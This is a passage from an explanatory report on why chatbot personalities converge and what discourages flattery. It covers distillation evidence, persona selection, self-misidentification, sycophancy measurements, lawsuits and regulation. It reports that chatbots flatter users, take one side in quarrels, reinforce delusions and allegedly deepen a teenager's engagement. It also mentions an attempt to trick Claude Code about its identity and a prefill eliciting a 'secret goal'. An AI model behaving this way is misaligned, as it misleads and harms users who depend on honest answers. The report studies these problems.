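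Some of the advisory's dates also seem inconsistent. It says DeepSeek extracted data between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but its list of sources includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025, months after R1's release in January. The agencies may have meant later updates of DeepSeek's models, or may have merged several periods into one list. The inconsistency doesn't refute the accusation, but it makes it hard to use the advisory to match a particular source to a particular change in tone.

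Hsiao (2026), in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models*, reports that prominent US developers have also built products on Chinese open models. These developers start with the whole model, including its manner, and have to train or instruct it if they want it to behave differently.

### Picking up a character from the web

A company's model can pick up the manner of a rival's chatbot even if the company never queries that chatbot. After pre-training, a model can continue many kinds of text, and developers turn it into an assistant by giving it a conversation between a user and an AI, so that it predicts what the AI would say. Before ChatGPT, models had to base that prediction mostly on science fiction and a few crude chatbots. Since late 2022, people have posted many chatbot answers online, along with articles about how chatbots talk, so a model trained on recent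 text has an existing character to imitate.

The spread of behaviour between companies' models follows from the persona selection model, the theory that post-training picks out and refines one of the characters a model learned to simulate in pre-training. Marks and colleagues write that information about earlier chatbots appears to influence the personas of current ones. They suggest that each generation may add to a shared concept of an AI assistant, which later models build on. They also expect that if developers did not shape a model's emotional language, it would mostly mimic language common in its pre-training data, especially that of earlier assistants.

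In their most vivid example, the researchers made Claude Opus 4 begin a private thought with the words "I should be careful not to reveal my secret goal of", and the model went on to name making paperclips. This goal is a stock example from stories and essays about dangerous AI, and Anthropic surely didn't train Claude to have it.

A model can pick up a chatbot's behaviour from descriptions of it, even without samples of its speech. In an experiment by Berglund and colleagues, cited by Marks and colleagues, a model was trained on many versions of the statement that an assistant called Pangolin responds in German, but on no examples of Pangolin doing so. When told to be Pangolin, the model answered in German. Thousands of articles saying that chatbots are cheerful and often use bullet points might affect the next chatbot in much the same way.

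Nobody has measured how much of a commercial chatbot's manner comes from chatbot-written web text in its pre-training data. The effect should be strongest in traits that the company doesn't target in post-training, since targeted training can override what the model learned from the web. A researcher could test the theory by pre-training two copies of a model, one on text from before ChatGPT's release and one on later text, then giving both the same light post-training. If the theory is right, only the second should sound like ChatGPT.

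### When a chatbot gives the wrong name

Models sometimes claim that another company made them, and people often take this as evidence that they were distilled from that company's models. *I'm Spartacus, No, I'm Spartacus* (2024) collected early examples. Google's Gemini-Pro said in Chinese that it was Wenxin, a chatbot from the Chinese company Baidu. Spark, from the Chinese company iFlytek, seemed to say that OpenAI had developed it and sent a user to an OpenAI web page. iFlytek blamed a common dataset that contained OpenAI links.

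That explanation is plausible, though it was convenient for iFlytek. If most of the conversations with an AI in a model's training text involve ChatGPT, "ChatGPT" is a sensible prediction of what comes after "I am". In a Chinese conversation, Wenxin would be a more likely answer, which explains Gemini's mistake better than the idea that Google copied Baidu. GPT-4 also called itself GPT-3, though OpenAI made both models and had no need to copy a competitor.

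What a model says about its identity also depends on how people ask. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) found that when researchers used developers' software to ask Gemini 2.0 Flash whether it was Claude, it typically said yes and added that Anthropic had trained it. A version of GPT-4o also readily identified itself as Claude when asked which version of Claude it was. These are leading questions, and a sycophantic model tends to agree with what the user suggests. Consumer apps can prevent the mistake with a system prompt that gives the model's name.

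In *STEMMA* (2026), researchers used adversarial prompts to make models misidentify themselves, and most of the false claims named Anthropic, OpenAI or Google. Distillation could explain this, since those companies' models are the ones a distiller would most want to copy. But people also write about these companies more than most others, so training on ordinary text that mentions them could explain it too.

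A chatbot that gives its own name correctly may still have been trained on Claude's answers, because a developer can replace "Claude" with its own product's name in every example before training. The September advisory says that MiniMax tried to trick Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, into believing it was a MiniMax product. Answers collected that way could use MiniMax's name but still sound like Claude.

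### Copying on purpose

Companies can read the guidelines that rivals publish for their chatbots, and Anthropic and OpenAI let anyone reuse the text of theirs. Marks and colleagues describe Anthropic's guidelines, known as Claude's constitution, as partly an attempt to create a new archetype for AI, which post-training then draws out of Claude. If pre-training on descriptions of AI shapes later chatbots, publishing the constitution online may also influence other companies' models, even if their staff never read it.

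Published methods may spread more effectively than published rules, because a company that reads a rule such as "be warm" still has to work out how to train a model to follow it. Maiya and colleagues released a character-training method that made three companies' models much more alike, but there is no public evidence that a large company has used it on a commercial chatbot.

Staff also take methods with them when they change companies. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, and John Schulman, who had helped lead post-training at OpenAI, moved there in August 2024. Kalyana Chadalavada joined Anthropic after working with Krishna on the nine-company comparison of personalities. If shared staff made chatbots alike, Claude and GPT should be unusually close, and in that comparison they were the closest of the 36 pairs. But the two companies' small models moved far apart in informality.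 Staff moves could plausibly spread behaviour, but there is almost no direct evidence that they do.

Product features are easier to date. These are the months when some users first got each one:

| Feature | Earliest of these companies | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Memory across conversations | OpenAI, February 2024 | Google, November 2024; xAI, April 2025; Anthropic, September 2025 |
| A choice of ready-made manners | Microsoft, March 2023 | xAI, late 2023; Anthropic, November 2024; OpenAI, August 2025 |
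| Published principles for a chatbot's behaviour | Anthropic, May 2023 | OpenAI, May 2024; Microsoft, September 2026 |

No single company led. OpenAI was first with memory, but it let people choose a tone more than two years after Microsoft, whose Bing chatbot offered "creative", "balanced" and "precise" settings. The later companies had certainly seen the earlier products and could have copied them. But memory would probably have spread without OpenAI's example, because users of every chatbot were annoyed at having to repeat themselves. Replika and other companion apps had also been remembering facts about their users for years.

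Copying a feature doesn't necessarily make chatbots' personalities more alike. If every chatbot has memory and a choice of tones, the products share a design, but their manner can vary more from user to user than before.

### Causes that need no copying

Krishna and colleagues call the similarity between chatbots "overdetermined", meaning that it has more causes than are needed to produce it. Companies train on similar text, recruit from overlapping pools of raters who share a culture, and work under similar safety constraints. If a rater who prefers numbered steps works for two companies, both companies' models will learn to use them. Companies also try to score well on the same public leaderboards.

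Safety pressure can lead different companies to make similar changes at around the same time. Character.AI stopped open-ended chats for under-18s in November 2025, and OpenAI restricted friend-like conversation with teenagers in 2026. Both had faced lawsuits and public alarm over young users, so each had reason to act without copying the other.

Customers also push chatbots towards similar behaviour, because an employer buying one for its staff wants clear, polite and inoffensive answers from any supplier. xAI moved towards that market in 2026, where some of Grok's distinctive traits would have been a liability.

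*Artificial Hivemind* found identical phrases in answers from DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o but didn't establish the cause. According to The Decoder's *Study warns AI could homogenize human creativity*, the paper suggests shared data, contamination from AI-written text and similar post-training as possible causes, and says the question still needs causal analysis. One of the shared phrases was "sleek, without compromising". Copywriters often wrote like that before chatbots existed, so both models could have learned it from adverts.

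### Telling copying from a common cause

A shared trait is evidence of copying only if it would be surprising without copying. Bayes' rule makes this exact:

odds of copying afterwards = odds before × P(trait if copied) / P(trait if not copied)

Suppose a new chatbot has a 20% chance of being a copy, or odds of 0.25, before anyone examines its answers. It often uses numbered steps, as do 95% of both copies and independently trained chatbots. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1, and the chance stays at 20%. The chatbot also has an odd habit that 60% of copies would acquire but only 2% of independently trained chatbots would have. The likelihood ratio for this habit is 60/2, or 30, which raises the odds to 7.5 and the chance of copying to 88%.

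Timing is another check, because the trait should appear only after the suspected source became available. The best evidence is a comparison with an otherwise identical model that never learned from the source.

*Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) came close to having all three. The researchers studied 12 public models descended from two Qwen models that DeepSeek had trained on answers from R1. Other groups had trained these 12 further, ten of them without any more answers from R1. To compare sentence structure rather than subject matter, the researchers replaced each word in the models' answers with its grammatical type, such as noun or verb, and counted sequences of three to five types. They then checked whether each model was unusually close to R1, compared with how close other candidate teachers were to it.

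The method identified R1 as the teacher of all 12 descendants, on both mathematical and conversational prompts. It also correctly found no sign of R1 in the two original Qwen models, which predate the distillation. A teacher's sentence patterns can evidently survive a good deal of later training. Jang and colleagues warn that candidate teachers with similar styles are hard to tell apart, and that failing to identify a teacher doesn't show there wasn't one.

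Here is how the main cases do on these tests:

| Case | Rare trait? | Right timing? | Absent without the source? | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1's sentence patterns in its descendants | Yes | Yes | Yes | Copying |
| Follow-up questions in the students of Yang and colleagues | No | Yes | Mostly | Copying, since the experiment controlled the source |
| Claude's manner in Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 | Fairly | Yes | Unknown | Probably copying |
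| Phrases shared by DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o | No | Yes | Unknown | Undecided |
| Gemini calling itself Claude | No | Yes | Unknown | Web text and leading questions |
| Orderly manner across nine companies | No | Unclear | Unknown | Common causes are enough |

Kimi K3 is the most important of these because it is a commercial product, not an experiment. Two separate kinds of evidence link its behaviour to Claude. Desai and colleagues found Claude's dry wit in K3's texts, and the US agencies say that Moonshot trained K3 on a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5. Customers' demands and safety rules might explain why K3 became more polite or careful, but they probably don't explain why it acquired one competitor's sense of humour.

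The evidence still has gaps. Moonshot hasn't released a version of K3 trained without Claude's answers. The agencies also list older Claude models among Moonshot's sources since mid-2025, yet language models had little trouble recognising Kimi K2.5 as Moonshot's own, so having some of Claude's answers may not be enough to make a model sound like Claude. Language models were also used to identify K3's style, and they can be poor at this. When Jang and colleagues asked two of them to name the teacher of R1's descendants from conversational answers, each got at most one of the 12 right. Applying the grammatical method to K3, with Claude among the candidates, would be a better test.

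The GLM-5.3 case is similar but slightly weaker. The advisory says that Z.AI had extracted data from both GPT-5.5 and Claude by mid-2026, but GLM-5.3 sounded like only one of them.

A company can make copying easier to prove by planting a quirk in its own chatbot and looking for it in other companies' chatbots. Yang and colleagues designed their follow-up questions for this purpose. Student models picked up the habit even when only about a fifth of the training answers contained it, and in a test with 20 people, answers with the planted habits got nearly the same ratings as ordinary ones. Outside the laboratory, follow-up questions would be a bad marker because so many chatbots already ask them. A useful marker has to be a rare habit that no rival would invent, but also unobtrusive enough that customers don't mind it.

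## What discourages companies from making chatbots flattering or habit-forming?

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew a version of ChatGPT within days of releasing it because the public ridiculed its flattery, even though people in the company's own tests had preferred that version. Business customers, lawsuits and regulators may also discourage flattery, though it is often hard to find a product that changed because of them.

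### Business customers

A firm that uses a chatbot to check contracts loses money if the chatbot approves a bad clause, so it probably wants an assistant that will disagree, though there is little evidence for this. After the GPT-4o episode, VentureBeat wrote that a business that owns its model's weights and controls the training doesn't have to fear an update that creates a "digital yes-man overnight". This is a journalist's advice, and it doesn't show that any firm changed supplier because of flattery.

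The people who pay for a business chatbot are rarely the people who use it. A manager may want it to criticize the staff's drafts bluntly, while the staff prefer praise and rate a flattering chatbot highly in the annual survey. A supplier could test whose preference has more influence on renewals by giving similar firms two versions of one model that differ only in how readily they agree, then comparing renewals after a year.

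Even if businesses want plainer assistants, consumers may not get them. OpenAI lets software developers stay on a dated version of a model, so a firm using one in April 2025 never received that month's flattering update and had no reason to complain. Businesses can also set their own tone through a system prompt. But Anthropic sells the same Claude models to businesses and the public, so business demand for a more critical Claude could also make it more critical of a consumer's cover letter. Claude's low sycophancy scores in the DarkBench tests fit this explanation, but Mistral also sells to businesses and its models scored worst.

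### Ridicule and outside tests

Ridicule works best against flattery that anyone can recognise. Willison (2025) reproduced part of a reply from an earlier version of ChatGPT to someone who proposed selling excrement as a novelty gift. The reply called one of the ideas "pure genius". The teasers that OpenAI cut in March 2026 were almost as easy to recognise, and TechRound lists "If you want…" among the phrases in the company's notes. But when a chatbot wrongly takes a user's side against their husband, a screenshot proves little, because readers haven't heard from the husband.

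Independent tests could expose problems like this if they named the chatbots. *I Told ChatGPT I Was a Scientist* (Illingworth, 2026) describes a report on climate information that UNESCO and University College London published in November 2026. Researchers challenged correct answers from 15 models. All 15 gave up a significant share of those answers, mostly at the first objection. The report scores 33 named models on their climate knowledge, but it doesn't break down the results of the challenges by model, so no company had a poor ranking on this test to improve.

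Illingworth then tested ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini with three false claims and three kinds of pressure, in 27 conversations. Only ChatGPT gave in, after Illingworth claimed to be a scientist. Nine conversations per chatbot are too few to rank them, but the test was inexpensive and anyone could repeat it with more claims.

Academic studies also tend to come out late, so a company can usually answer a bad result by pointing out that it concerns an old model. TWiT's *Will AI Tell You When You're Wrong?* (2026) describes research from the University of Cincinnati and Texas A&M in which repeated pushback could get chatbots to accept that the Earth is flat. When Cincinnati publicised the work in November 2026, it said that AI companies had made substantial changes since the study.

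### What the companies measure

Companies can test their current models and see real conversations, which outsiders mostly can't do. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) began with a random sample of a million conversations from March and April 2026, which filtering for unique users reduced to about 639,000. A classifier then found roughly 38,000 in which people asked what they should do in their own lives, such as whether to take a job.

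Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded the answers on whether Claude was willing to push back, kept its position when challenged, praised ideas in proportion to their merit and spoke frankly.

| Conversations | Share with sycophantic behaviour |
|---|---|
| All personal guidance | 9% |
| Spirituality | 38% |
| Relationships | 25% |
| Any subject, user pushed back | 18% |
| Any subject, user didn't push back | 9% |

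Relationships accounted for 12% of the guidance conversations, and therefore for about a third of the sycophantic ones:

0.12 × 0.25 / 0.09 ≈ 0.33

Claude often agreed that the other person was in the wrong after hearing only the user's account. It also helped users interpret ordinary friendliness as romantic interest when they asked it to.

Anthropic links the high rate for relationships to pushback, which occurred in 21% of those conversations and an average of 15% in other domains. But if pushback adds nine percentage points to the risk, six points more pushback should raise the rate by only about half a point (0.06 × 9 ≈ 0.5). The rate for relationships was 16 points above the overall rate. Unless pushback has a far larger effect in conversations about relationships than elsewhere, most of the gap must come from something else, perhaps the one-sided stories.

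Anthropic used the study to train Claude. It wrote artificial relationship problems based on the ways people had pushed back, and had Claude answer each one twice. Another copy of Claude then graded the answers against Claude's constitution. This step rewards Claude for following a written standard instead of for pleasing users, the signal that went wrong at OpenAI.

Anthropic tested its next models, Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Mythos Preview, on real conversations in which older models had been sycophantic. Each model had to continue the conversation from partway through, as if it had written the earlier flattering replies itself. In relationship conversations, Opus 4.7 was sycophantic half as often as Opus 4.6, and both models also improved on other subjects.

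Anthropic says it can't tell how much of this came from the new training data, since much else changed between the models. The test conversations came from people who had pressed the feedback button, who may not be typical users. Choosing conversations in which older models had failed may also have biased the comparison against those models. Still, this is better evidence that Anthropic deliberately reduced sycophancy than a statement of good intentions would be.

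OpenAI admitted in May 2025 that it had been researching emotional reliance and mirroring, where a chatbot reflects a user's mood or opinions back, but had not included either in its pre-release checks. Its best-known sycophancy figures since then are for GPT-5. The model improved in targeted tests, and early measurements of real use showed excessive agreement falling by 69% among free users and 75% among subscribers, according to PCWPlus' *Egy korszak véget ér*. That Hungarian article came out in October 2026, so the press was still repeating figures for a model from August 2025.

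OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) opens with the seven most important things to know about the model's safety, and sycophancy isn't among them. The card does say that the model should not encourage exclusive or dependency-forming relationships with users of any age. OpenAI also built its protections for under-18s into the model's training. The model did better than GPT-5.6 Sol on emotional reliance in difficult under-18 test cases based on real use, though a model could pass that test and still flatter users about the quality of their work.

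Anthropic's 9% and OpenAI's figure of under 6% for GPT-5 come from different questions and graders, so they don't show which chatbot flatters less. Companies also choose which figures to publish, and they have a reason to publish a test after their score improves. xAI is an exception, because it reported that sycophancy had roughly tripled in Grok 4.1. It reported a large improvement five months later, though it could have fixed the problem without telling anyone.

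### Lawsuits

In February 2026, a California court brought together twelve lawsuits that blame ChatGPT for psychological harm and, in some cases, deaths, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). The plaintiffs say ChatGPT reinforced delusions and endorsed suicidal thoughts. By December 1, Judge Ethan Schulman in San Francisco was overseeing 33 coordinated cases, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026).

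Tech Justice Law, which represents some of the families, says in its *Case Update* that the first group of cases arose from GPT-4o. The newer case, reported by The San Francisco Focal, concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old who died in April 2026, two months after OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT. His family alleges that ChatGPT took on the role of a philosophy mentor and made dark statements designed to deepen his engagement, which, if true, would mean that withdrawing GPT-4o didn't end the problem.

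Much depends on whether ChatGPT is a product or a service. The maker of a defective product can be liable for the harm it causes even if the maker was careful. If ChatGPT is a service, as OpenAI argues, the families would generally have to prove that OpenAI was careless. In an earlier case, Megan Garcia sued Character.AI over her son's death, and the court treated the chatbot as a product because she blamed its design (McWaters and Stubblefield, 2026). Judges in California don't have to follow that early ruling, which came from a federal court in Florida. Character.AI and its co-defendant, Google, agreed in January 2026 to settle with Garcia and several other families, so no jury decided whether the design was defective.

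SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product* reports that in March 2026 a California jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in designing addictive features that harmed young users. An AI company that gives its companions streaks and relationship levels has reason to worry about this verdict.

State governments are suing too. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) explains that Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026 and eight more states followed on October 14. The states mainly accuse OpenAI of claiming that its products were safe when they weren't. They also cite sycophancy and imitation of human emotion as evidence that OpenAI manipulated users to increase engagement and build dependency. Unfortunately, if reassuring statements about safety can lead to a lawsuit, a company's lawyers may advise it to publish fewer of them, including test results.

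Google, like OpenAI, has been sued. Law360's *Google Sued Over Claims Its School AI Fueled Suicide Plot* covers a suit by a North Carolina couple who say a version of Gemini on school laptops led their 13-year-old daughter into a "life-threatening obsession".

If all 33 plaintiffs in California won $10 million each, a figure chosen only for illustration, OpenAI would pay $330 million once. Losing 1% of its subscribers would cost it $240 million a year. If flattery kept that 1% from leaving, the revenue would exceed the damages within about 17 months. The states' cases could be more expensive, because consumer laws often set a penalty for each violation, and new deaths would bring new lawsuits. Bad publicity and the risk that courts will release internal messages add to the pressure.

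Several design changes followed lawsuits. OpenAI introduced parental controls in September 2025, a month after the parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine sued it over his death. Character.AI ended open-ended chats for under-18s that November. Lawsuits probably hastened both changes, though regulators and the press were also putting pressure on the companies. The changes mainly protect minors and people in crisis, which is where the legal risk is. An adult who sends a bad cover letter because a chatbot praised it, for example, has no realistic legal case.

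### Laws and regulators

The first laws on companion chatbots deal mostly with disclosure and suicide. These are some of the main measures from 2025 that bear on personality:

| Measure | Status | What it requires or would have required |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 5 | Applies since February 2025 | No manipulative or deceptive techniques that materially distort behaviour and cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm |
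| New York's AI companion law | In force since November 2025 | A procedure for responding to signs of suicidal thoughts, and a notice at least every three hours of continued use that the companion isn't human |
| California's SB 243 | In force since January 2026 | A published procedure on suicidal thoughts, disclosure that the chatbot is AI if people could be misled, and break reminders at least every three hours for users known to be minors |
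| California's AB 1064 | Vetoed in October 2025 | No companion chatbots for children if they could foreseeably harm a child by, for example, putting validation ahead of accuracy or safety |
| China's rules on humanlike AI | Draft from December 2025 | No making dependence a design goal, and a reminder to pause after two hours of continuous use |

AB 1064 came closest to regulating flattery itself. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, saying its broad restrictions might amount to a complete ban on minors using the chatbots it covered. An early version of SB 243 would also have restricted unpredictable rewards and other ways of encouraging more use, but lawmakers removed that part before passing the bill.

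Break reminders only weakly limit habit-forming talk. A teenager who chats for 40 minutes six times a day spends four hours with the chatbot and might never see one. OpenAI also added reminders during long sessions in August 2025, before California passed its law. Notices that a chatbot is AI probably do little about flattery either, since labelling replies as AI didn't make them less persuasive in experiments by Cheng and colleagues.

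In September 2025, the US Federal Trade Commission ordered Alphabet, Character.AI, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to explain how they make money from engagement with companion chatbots and how they test for harm to children. The orders did not require changes to any product, but the answers could still be valuable because they might include information that outside researchers lack, such as how a warmer manner affects daily use.

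### Does subtle flattery survive?

These pressures may remove only the flattery that people notice. In September 2026, TechRadar's *ChatGPT will glaze anyone regardless* reported that users found recent versions of ChatGPT less relentlessly agreeable than GPT-4o, but asked whether the flattery had decreased or just become harder to spot. In 2025, Fortune quoted an expert who thought targeted fixes might bring small improvements, but a full solution would require deeper changes to how companies develop and train models.

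Decent evidence supports this worry. Between Grok 4 and Grok 4.20, xAI roughly halved the rate at which Grok accepted false hints, but Grok adapted its answers to users' beliefs about as often as before. Conlon and Schwardmann measured bias in which side a chatbot's arguments favour, which is harder to notice than gushing, and found no decline across models released since 2024. If embarrassment and lawsuits had reduced this bias much, the newer models should have been less sycophantic.

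Researchers can measure subtle flattery too, and track it from one model to the next. Anthropic's study is a start, since its grader checked for one-sided verdicts as well as extravagant praise. But the grader was another Claude model, so it may miss the same things Claude misses. A company that trains against its own test can also raise the score more than it improves the behaviour.

A better test would present the same quarrel from both sides, as the presenter Mikah Sargent did with ChatGPT in the episode that TWiT describes. Suppose a researcher writes 100 quarrels and gives a chatbot each person's version in a separate conversation. If the chatbot sides with the speaker in 70% of the 200 conversations, or 140, it must have told both people they were right in at least 40 quarrels, because there are only 100. The researcher doesn't have to decide who was right to work this out. If the researcher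 kept the quarrels secret, companies couldn't train on them, and the same 100 would work for each new model.
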